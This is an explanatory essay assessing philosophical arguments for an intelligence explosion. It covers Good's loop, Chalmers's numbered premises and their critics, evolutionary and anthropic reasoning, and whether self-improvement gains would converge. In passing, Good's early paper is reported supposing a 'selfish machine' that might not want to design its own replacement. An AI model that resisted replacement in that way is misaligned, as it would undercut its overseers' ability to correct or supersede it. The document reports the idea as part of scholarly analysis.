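# How to evaluate philosophical arguments for superintelligence and an intelligence explosion

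## The argument for an intelligence explosion and why it is hard to assess

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, rapid rise to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond that of any human) in which each generation of AI systems designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good published the argument for it in the 1960s, and the philosopher David Chalmers restated it with numbered premises in 2010. Philosophers are well suited to assess the parts of the argument that depend on what words such as "intelligence" mean, but other parts depend on facts about machines and research that no definition can settle. If the argument is sound, the stakes are large. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits and the end of the human race among the possible dangers. These stakes help explain why people keep returning to the argument, but they don't affect whether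 it is sound.

### Good's reasoning

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mainly about how a brain, natural or artificial, might represent meaning, and its argument about an explosion takes three sentences. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine could design one better than itself. The new machine could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.

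Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough". Later quotations often omit this proviso, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it. The machine's docility matters a great deal for whether an intelligence explosion would go well for people, but doesn't affect whether one would happen.

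Chalmers adds that people designed the first machine, which Good left unsaid. With this addition, the first round of the loop nearly follows from the definition. Later rounds do not, because the definition compares the first machine only with humans. Each later step, such as from the second machine to the third, requires a further claim about how design ability grows with intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

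Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had made the same argument more concretely and with hedges that the three famous sentences of 1965 omit. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to explode at that point, meaning that it would advance far faster than ever before. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he thought this unlikely. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing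 larger.

### Chalmers's premises

Those three sentences begin at a point where an ultraintelligent machine already exists, and so they give no reason to expect one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from the present and reaches superintelligence in stages, with a label for each. *AI*, in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. (A chess program is not AI in this sense, whatever people ordinarily call it.) *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, his label for superintelligence, lies at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person lies beyond a mouse. The argument then runs, in slightly altered wording:

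1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls premise 1 the equivalence premise, premise 2 the extension premise and premise 3 the amplification premise. He supports equivalence mainly by appealing to brain emulation and evolution, and extension by pointing out that people improve almost every computing product soon after it appears. Amplification uses Good's loop but starts with an AI+, which need only be somewhat better than the best human, whereas Good's machine *far* surpasses every human. This lower starting point is easier to reach, but more of the improvement must then come from the loop.

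Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, "soon after" to mean within decades, and "before too long" to mean within the sum of the waits in the three premises. He chose these figures to be cautious, since many advocates talk of decades for the first stage and years or even days for the last. His own credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 was over one half. That figure applies only to the equivalence premise, and he gave no comparable figure for the conclusion.

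A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include a nuclear war, a decision by people or their machines that an explosion would be bad, and the reluctance of Good's selfish machine. Chalmers deliberately avoided counting everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because the argument would then amount only to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

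A writer on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk. He objected mainly that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++, which he considered a serious fault in a philosophy talk. Chalmers defines the terms in the published paper, but the definitions still assume that intelligence can be compared between very different systems, and he acknowledges that people may question this.

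### The speed explosion

Another argument often appears alongside Good's and is easy to confuse with it. Computers have long doubled in speed at regular intervals. If human-level AI systems took over processor design, faster processors would make the designers faster, and they would need less time for the next doubling. Chalmers calls the outcome a speed explosion and traces the argument to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher. The best-known version comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In it, each doubling takes two years of work as the designers experience time. The first doubling after AI reaches human level therefore takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, then three months, and so on.

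The intervals add up to a finite total:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, the machines run at 2ⁿ times their starting speed, and 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. Ten doublings make them about a thousand times faster and end about a day and a half before the four-year mark. The infinitely many remaining doublings would have to fit into that day and a half. Chalmers grants that this is physically impossible, but replies that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so even a process that hits them could go far beyond us first.

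Yudkowsky himself did not defend the series for long. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, explained that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback and not as a technical argument. He saw no justification for continuing the doubling forever, or for assuming that AI designers would have exactly human abilities. He also pointed out that the series leaves out gains in intelligence altogether. (He had not become a sceptic. He expected the real process to be faster.)

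That omission separates the two explosions. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. A machine that had the thoughts of an average engineer a thousand times faster could do a great deal of engineering, and might be very dangerous or very useful, but it would not be AI+ by this definition. Intelligence could also grow without any gain in speed. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last and took two years, intelligence would rise about elevenfold in fifty years without faster hardware, though this assumes that "10% more intelligent" has a clear meaning. Chalmers also describes a combined case, in which each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, those machines would be about a thousand times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. A chart of processor speeds is therefore directly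 relevant to the speed explosion but tells us very little about Good's argument.

### Other meanings of "singularity"

People often call an intelligence explosion "the singularity", but they also use the word for other things. Chalmers sorts the uses by strictness. In the loosest, ever faster technological change leads to consequences that nobody can predict. In the strictest, speed and intelligence go to infinity, as in the combined process just described. His "core" sense lies between these and is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not speed also explodes or anything becomes infinite. He reserves the word for the core sense, which is a good rule because evidence for the loose sense is easy to find. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who brought the term into wide use, leaned towards unpredictability. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* describes writers who felt "an opaque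 wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. Someone could find the future that hard to predict without believing that machines will ever design better machines.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016), of the London think tank Sapience Project, concluded that every careful account of a singularity expected by the middle of this century combines three components. The first is superintelligence, which he takes to be intelligence so far above ours that an IQ score would no longer measure anything. The second is acceleration, or growth at an increasing rate in some quantity. That quantity is intelligence for Good, computation per dollar for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and economic output for others. The third is discontinuity, a turning point in history past which present understanding fails. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which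 an outside observer can see nothing. The turning point could last a few hours or several decades.

Someone can accept some of these components and reject others. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the arrival of superintelligence would be more momentous than earlier steps in cosmic evolution. Chaisson could consistently accept Chalmers's whole argument, because discontinuity is in neither its premises nor its conclusion. The argument's only hint of acceleration is the phrase "soon after".

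Eden also separates a singularity of machines from one in which people enhance their own brains, and he blames much of the confusion in the public debate on mixing them up. Chalmers's use of "artificial" covers some of both, since it includes brains with implanted computing parts. He expects such implants to be a first stage at best, because a biological core would limit both speed and design.

### Why the argument is speculative

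The argument is hard to assess because it concerns what systems that do not yet exist would do. The amplification premise is entirely about the design ability of an AI+, which nobody can test.

An intelligence explosion also has no close precedent. Evolution produced more intelligent creatures from less intelligent ones through variation and selection, without any animal designing its offspring, and Chalmers mentions it only as an indirect example. People have used each generation of computers to design the next, but humans still did the designing. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving program, the Gödel machine, in 2003, but nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote. Chalmers's clearest example of a system that can amplify intelligence is humanity, which would do so by creating AI+. Whether humanity can do this is part of what the argument has to establish.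 Good's early definition of "explosive" rules out any precedent because it excludes everything that has already happened in science.

The argument is also hard to assess because its conclusion goes far beyond the available evidence. If researchers came to agree that some system matches an average human across the board, that would settle the equivalence premise. The extension premise would still be a forecast, and the amplification premise would be a forecast about what follows if the extension premise comes true. Evidence from present systems gets weaker at each stage because the systems in question look less and less like present ones. The generous time limits add to the difficulty. Chalmers's equivalence premise says "within centuries", so AI research could stall for fifty years without contradicting it.

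In 2010 Chalmers suspected that this speculative flavour had kept academics away, and he reported that most of the discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities. His paper drew 26 commentaries, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*. By late 2026 AI companies were openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer found the change from old theoretical idea to Silicon Valley technique so abrupt "as to defy belief".

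Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. It is the mechanism of an intelligence explosion, but it could occur without causing one. Conitzer notes that the process might fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI of the same general kind. People also disagree about how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which anyone should go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and the members soon found that they had to clarify the term. It might apply even if people still carry out some of the steps and AI speeds up the rest, which Conitzer observes seems to be happening already. It is also unclear whether it applies if AI does everything and people only supply hardware and approve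 its proposals. A company could truthfully announce recursive self-improvement in the weakest of these senses without having shown anything about Good's loop.

Conitzer thinks a number of hacking incidents have made the risk that AI poses to computer security undeniable, but that there is less direct evidence for recursive self-improvement. In a small experiment, he asked an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, without help, and when he asked for improvements it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far less capable than the system that built it, whereas Good's loop requires a successor better than its designer. Conitzer was not surprised, given how little computing power an ordinary user gets, and he presumes that more capable systems inside the companies use far more. He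 still finds it unclear how strongly such successes support the idea that an AI system could create a significantly more capable successor on its own.

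## What stating the premises achieves and what it leaves unclear

Chalmers numbered his premises so that disagreement would have to be specific. His argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if all three premises are, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Once they say which one, others can see what else they are committed to. For example, one way to reject the equivalence premise is to hold that the brain is not a mechanical system. That is a large claim about biology, and a critic who only meant that AI forecasts are exaggerated may not want to make it. Numbering the premises moves the dispute to Chalmers's arguments for each one, but it doesn't make his overall argument conclusive, and he did not think it was.

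### Emulating a brain

His main argument for the equivalence premise is about brain emulation. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. In slightly altered wording, Chalmers argues:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
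4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers then sorts the best-known philosophical critics of AI by the step they reject. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, to argue that humans are more than machines (step 1). Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computer could emulate human thought (step 2). John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might have no mind or intelligence at all (step 3). Chalmers replies to Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, for instance, builders could use those too. He sets Searle and Block aside by stipulating that intelligence means intelligent behaviour, so the conclusion is only about what an AI++ would do, whether or not it understands or experiences anything. He accepts that limit because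 machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

These replies don't rule out every form of dualism. If a nonphysical mind helps control the brain, and nobody can copy its influence, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this stronger kind.

The weakest step is the second, because of the words "before long". Chalmers supports it with the claim that simulations can match microphysical processes as closely as we like. Even if that is true, it shows only that emulation is possible in principle, and it might still take ten thousand years. Arkady Plotnitsky, a philosopher and cultural theorist, suggested in one of the 26 commentaries on the paper that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers replied with a rough schedule. By the end of this century, we could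 probably simulate individual cells and their connections very well. He allowed a second century for any remaining structure inside neurons and across the whole brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and conceded that they were not science. So the premise still depends on a guess about the pace of neuroscience, even when it is written out as a numbered step.

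### The evolutionary argument

The other argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The weak step is inferring that people can succeed because evolution did, since evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck.

Intelligence may be very unlikely to evolve even though it evolved on Earth, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors, because nobody is around to observe the planets where intelligence didn't evolve. This is called an observation selection effect.

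Whether our existence is evidence at all then depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, because you exist. Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with an example. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten.

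With self-sampling alone, heads and tails start out equally likely. Under heads you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and under tails you had a 1% chance, so the probability of heads is now 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. With self-indication added, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because there are a hundred times as many people under tails. Your room number exactly cancels that advantage, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

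On the self-sampling view, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily. All such beings come from planets where it did evolve, however rare those planets are. On the self-indication view, our existence is overwhelming evidence that it evolves easily. If easy and hard evolution start out equally likely, easy evolution ends up 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution. Evidence this strong is suspicious, because someone who reasons this way should stay confident in easy evolution even if the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom grant that some people may object to learning so much about biology with almost no observation.

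People who do object need facts that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own line of descent, but not necessarily much of it elsewhere. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. This suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a primitive nervous system did not take extraordinary luck. Such luck could still have been needed earlier, to produce the nervous system itself, which evolved only once, or later, to get from a crow's level of intelligence to a human's.

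The timing of evolution is also evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve. Earth would probably have stayed habitable for about another billion years. If intelligence needed many steps that each normally take longer than a planet's habitable life, the rare planets that completed them all would tend to do so near the end of that life. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Shulman and Bostrom cite, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as ours if there were seven such steps. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. But the model limits the number of hard steps and not how hard each one was, so a single extremely improbable step would fit the timing. The timing also suggests that intelligence wasn't very easy to evolve, because it would then probably have taken much less than four billion years.

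Even if evolution wasn't especially lucky in producing intelligence, the argument still has to show why its success means engineers could succeed too. One idea is to repeat evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating that many through a billion years of evolution, in one year of running time, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed about 10¹⁶, and a century of progress at the rate of the time would reach only the bottom of the range. Engineers could skip much of the evolutionary process, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. The other idea is that if blind evolution could solve the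 problem, it can't be extremely difficult for clever people. That assumes some optimism about what clever people can do, which needs separate evidence, and anyone optimistic enough wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without crippling it. Chalmers accepted much of this and made emulation his primary argument and evolution a secondary one. Stating the premises worked well here, since the objection was aimed at one step and he changed his case in response. The objection did not defeat the equivalence premise, because one sound argument is enough to support it. Defeating a supporting argument removes a reason to believe the premise but does not show that the premise is false.

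### Extendible methods

Chalmers turns his point about the steady improvement of computing products into an argument for the extension premise. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. He argues:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, we will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
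3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

Chalmers says that steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition, so only step 1 needs a defence. But step 3 doesn't seem to follow. AI need only match an average human, while AI+ has to exceed the most intelligent one. An easy improvement to a machine of average intelligence might produce one that is only slightly above average, which would be an extension without being AI+. He later wrote that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough for this premise. That may be right, but it depends on how wide the range of human intelligence is compared with the improvements that engineers can easily make, and we can't settle that from the definition.

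Step 1 has a different problem, which is that some ways of producing intelligence are not extendible. Chalmers's own example is biological reproduction, since better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't extendible on its own either, because a more accurate emulation of an average brain is only a closer copy of an average brain. But emulation is also his main reason for expecting AI. If AI arrives that way, premise 1 will have come true through a method that gives premise 2 no direct support.

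Chalmers's first answer is that emulation would probably soon lead to an extendible method, because emulated brains could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and researchers could modify them or study them to learn how thinking works. His second is that if AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it, and people could then improve that process. The second answer relies partly on the evolutionary argument, which he later demoted. That answer is stronger if AI comes from machine learning, as the leading systems of 2026 do, because a learning process is his standard example of something people can keep improving.

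Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that premise 2 doesn't need unlimited extension and that his case for premise 3, which McDermott was attacking, doesn't use extendibility at all. That reply is correct, and it would have been hard to give if the premises had not been separate. But *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the guest editor's overview of the commentaries, describes McDermott as also doubting more modest extension. On this account, direct programming may not be extendible, and hardware breakthroughs come in unpredictable jumps. Those doubts bear on premise 2, and Chalmers's reply does not address them.

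### "Within centuries"

The long time limit makes the equivalence premise much easier to defend. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that existing AI shows that human-level AI is far off. Chalmers replied that this might count against a forecast of years, and perhaps decades, but hardly counts against one of centuries. But the long limit also makes the premise less informative. People who expect human-level AI in 2040 and people who expect it in 2290 can both accept the premise, though they would presumably make very different plans. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but the premise doesn't include even that rough estimate.

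Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be significant. He thought that the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade, and the continuing development of human culture would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that Hanson had overlooked the time limit. Three points per decade for 300 years is 90 points, which might take people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. Hanson expected growth to speed up, but Chalmers objected that Hanson gave no argument for so large a speed-up.

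That is a little unfair to Hanson. As Awret notes, Hanson accepted all three premises but preferred to extrapolate from long-run historical and economic trends. Economic growth did speed up enormously with farming and again with industry, and whether another jump of that size is due is a question for economic history. Still, the exchange shows how much Chalmers's argument depends on his time limit, which has to be long enough to allow for slow neuroscience and short enough to rule out ordinary progress.

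Hanson's objection also points to a gap that adding a time limit would not close. The conclusion is only that AI++ will exist, whoever designs it. If human researchers built an AI++ in 2250 with no help from earlier AI systems, the conclusion would be true without an intelligence explosion. Good's loop appears only in the support for premise 3, so someone could accept every line of the numbered argument and still doubt that machines will ever design better machines.

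### "Absent defeaters"

The phrase "absent defeaters" means that the claim is not refuted if a catastrophe or a choice prevents the outcome. Massimo Pigliucci, the philosopher who wrote the Rationally Speaking post about the 2009 talk, thought that it reduced the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". But Chalmers counts as defeaters only things that stop a system from using a capacity it has. Suppose that well-funded researchers spend several peaceful centuries trying to build something as intelligent as themselves, and fail because nobody can find a way. The argument would then have failed without any defeater occurring, so the claim is not trivial.

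The boundary blurs when resources run short. Chalmers admits in a footnote that a shortage could count either as an unfavourable circumstance, which is a defeater, or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He thinks this won't matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to test the argument. If an AI+ exists but progress stops because each new design needs a hundred times as much electricity as the last, an advocate can call this a defeater and keep the argument, while a sceptic can call it the failure of premise 3. To settle the matter, they would need to agree beforehand on how to classify such a shortage.

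Jesse Prinz, another philosopher in the symposium, argued that a defeater is likely. He used Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, on which advanced civilisations may run so many simulated worlds that most beings like us live in one. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are probably simulations run by superintelligent beings. He thought those beings would destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them. He added that we might also destroy ourselves in more ordinary ways, such as through war or environmental damage.

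Chalmers replied to the simulated version that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, without watching them, and collect the statistics at the end. An unwatched simulation poses little danger to those running it, so they would have little reason to shut ours down. Both this reply and Prinz's argument rest on guesses about how such beings would behave. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" to the ordinary dangers, and said that he was content with the conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

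So Prinz could be right that superintelligence will never exist and the argument would still be sound, because it only concerns what intelligent systems can do if they try and nothing stops them. Most people who ask about superintelligence want to know whether it will happen, and for that they need a separate estimate of how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers gives no figure, but he says that defeaters seem to him the most serious obstacle and that the most likely ones involve motivation, since people or machines may not want to build more intelligent successors or may actively prevent it. By his own account, then, the argument leaves out what is most likely to stop an explosion. He offers little evidence about these motivations. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, since a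 foreign power might then build it first.

### The undefined terms

The definitions that Pigliucci missed in the talk are in the paper, but some are clearer than others. For AI and AI+, we only need to rank systems by intelligence to ask whether a machine has reached the average human or passed the best one. For AI++, we also need to measure the distances between them, because the machine must be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. We can't tell from a ranking when a machine has gone that far, just as we can't tell from the order in which runners finished how far apart they were.

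Chalmers assumes a measure of intelligence for simplicity, but says we can instead pick a narrower ability that people can compare between systems, such as programming, and ask whether that would explode. This avoids the dispute about what intelligence is. However, the conclusion then covers only programming and whatever else improves along with it, and Chalmers calls it an open question how much else would. Pigliucci had heard some version of this proposal in the talk and complained that the ability stayed unspecified. His complaint still partly applies to the paper, which gives programming as a candidate without settling on it.

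### The 2012 symposium

Chalmers and Awret planned the symposium at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010. By Chalmers's count, the 26 commentaries that followed came from nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers and a mixture of others, including a physicist, a psychiatrist and two writers. About four firmly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, among them Hanson and Prinz, and about seven were outright sceptics. (That makes 25. He leaves out Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness.)

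These figures are weak evidence of what experts believed. The journal invited many of the contributors, Chalmers sorted them himself, and by his estimate only about twelve of the articles were mainly about whether a singularity or AI will happen. Hanson counts as a sceptic although he accepted all three premises. But the symposium was a reasonable trial of the method, because Chalmers had written out the premises so that sceptics would say which of them they rejected. He thought this had partly worked. Of the seven outright sceptics, only Plotnitsky, McDermott and the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord engaged with the premises in detail. The other four expressed doubts without really addressing his arguments.

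Awret's overview suggests a somewhat better result, since he was able to assign three of those four to particular steps. He reads the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen as rejecting both the claim that the brain is a machine and the claim that we will be able to emulate it. He takes Aleksander to be questioning the assumption behind premise 3, that more intelligence brings a matching gain in design ability. Chalmers, by contrast, was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on that assumption. The numbered premises helped Awret locate objections that the commentators had not located themselves, although he and Chalmers did not always locate them in the same place.

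Supporters also bypassed the premises. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable, because only artificial intelligence could survive and steer the final collapse of the universe. Jürgen Schmidhuber thought the abstract discussion should stop, since research on his own self-improving programs was close to its goal. Chalmers said he didn't know enough physics to judge Tipler's argument fully, but doubted that it required more than human-level intelligence. He also noted that the implementation of Schmidhuber's programs lagged far behind the theory.

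## The repeated step: does a better designer build a still better designer?

Premise 3 of Chalmers's argument, that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, is the only premise that depends on Good's loop. He defends it by induction, which mathematicians use to prove that something holds for every whole number. They show that it holds for the first number, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. In Chalmers's argument, each number stands for a generation of machines.

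### The induction, line by line

Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be whoever built it, whether human or machine. The Greek letter δ (delta) stands for the amount by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀. Chalmers counts one system as *significantly* more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. After AI₁, each AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ built and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. In slightly altered wording, the argument has four lines:

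1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

Line 1 is true by definition. Line 3 is close to arithmetic, since enough steps of a fixed size will cover any finite distance. Chalmers treats δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times, which rules out the objection that no number of steps adds up to superintelligence.

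Line 2 is the crucial step in the argument. It depends on the claim that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than its builder, it can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its builder could. Suppose a person who scores 100 for intelligence builds a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10% more intelligent than the person, so the best machine it can build should score 10% higher than the best the person can build. The person can build a machine that scores at least 110, so the machine can build one that scores at least 121. The same reasoning applies to the machine that scores 121.

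This claim rests on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Almost everything else in the case for premise 3 is definition or arithmetic, which is why Chalmers says that denying the thesis is perhaps the most promising way to resist the premise. In his reply to the commentaries, he added that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis and on the structure of "intelligence space", meaning which kinds of intelligent system are possible and how easily a designer can get from one to another. He therefore regretted that no commentator had focused on the thesis.

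The thesis only needs to hold for one type of system, for one value of δ, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

The labels make it easy to miss a problem with the first step, though. If people build AI₁, a research community will probably build it. AI₁ only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent individual to count as AI+, so it could still be a worse designer than the community that built it. Thousands of copies of AI₁ might match that community, but only if copies working together design as well as a group of different people.

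The four lines also leave out time. To get "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains, so later steps should be quicker. How much quicker they need to be depends on δ, the gap that the first success happened to leave. If every generation is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold gain takes about 49 generations, which fit into thirty years if each takes about seven months. If every generation is only 0.1% better, the same gain takes about 4,600 generations, so each must take less than two and a half days. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that some ways of improving AI take seconds, such as redesigning the software around a model, while others take decades, such as replacing the current method of making chips.

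### When the gains shrink

Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with two other patterns. In each case the builder of the first machine scores 100.

| Generation | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … |
|---|---|---|---|
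| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 | 155.3 |

If each gain is half the previous one, every machine still builds one more intelligent than itself, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh making the same point: a system might improve itself infinitely many times while its overall change in intelligence stays bounded. So even if better designers always build better machines, there could still be no explosion if the gains shrink too quickly.

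Some definitions of an explosion leave this out. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) defines one as a state in which each AI creates a more intelligent AI "up to some limit of intelligence or resources". The halving series arguably fits that definition, even though it stops at 121.

Shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. Ord points out that gains can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the generation number, and still add up without limit. The percentages in the last column follow this pattern, so its machines would eventually pass any level. But a hundredfold gain would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, or nearly two trillion years at one generation per second. Showing that there is no ceiling is therefore not enough to support "soon after".

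The last two columns are also identical for the first two generations. Someone who had seen only those results couldn't tell whether the series was heading for a ceiling. Ord concludes more generally that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will run away unless we already know a lot about the shape of the curve.

### McDermott's objection

McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, raised the convergence objection. Chalmers quotes him as calling the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one", will reach a limit, as the halving series does. Chalmers replied that McDermott appeared to have overlooked the definition of δ, which requires every generation to improve on the last by at least the same amount.

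He is right about the definition. If AI₁ beat its builder by 10%, then an AI₂ has to beat AI₁ by 10%, and the machine at 115.5 doesn't. So the halving series is not a series of AIₙ in his sense. But if real machines follow that series, there will be an AI₁ and never an AI₂. Line 2 will then be false and the argument unsound, as McDermott said.

The reply answers the charge that the argument overlooks convergence. It would assume what is in dispute if we used it as a reason to expect constant gains, because defining AI₂ doesn't give anyone the ability to build one. Chalmers doesn't use it that way. He accepts that a critic can question line 2, and says only that the formal point gives no reason to do so. That is fair, because describing a series that converges is not evidence that machine design follows it. Only evidence about research can show which series is more realistic.

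### Changing the scale

All these percentages can change with the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose each generation scores 10% higher than the last, so that scores rise from 100 to 10,672 over 49 generations. If we record the base-10 logarithm of each score instead, the scores go from 2 to about 4, so intelligence has only doubled. If we convert each score x into x/(x + 100), the builder scores 0.5 and the 49th machine 0.99, and later gains shrink towards zero because no score can reach 1. An advocate who claims constant gains and a sceptic who claims vanishing ones could therefore be describing the same machines.

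The same progress in chess programs can be linear or exponential, depending on how it is measured. Ord notes that researchers usually rate the programs by Elo score, which is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength. On the usual version of the scale, 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. Both descriptions are correct, and it isn't clear that either scale is the natural one.

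Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitions well enough for "AI++" to mean something far beyond human intelligence. This rules out contrived scales, but our intuitions come from comparing people with one another and with animals. They may not help us judge how far apart two machines are when both are much more intelligent than we are.

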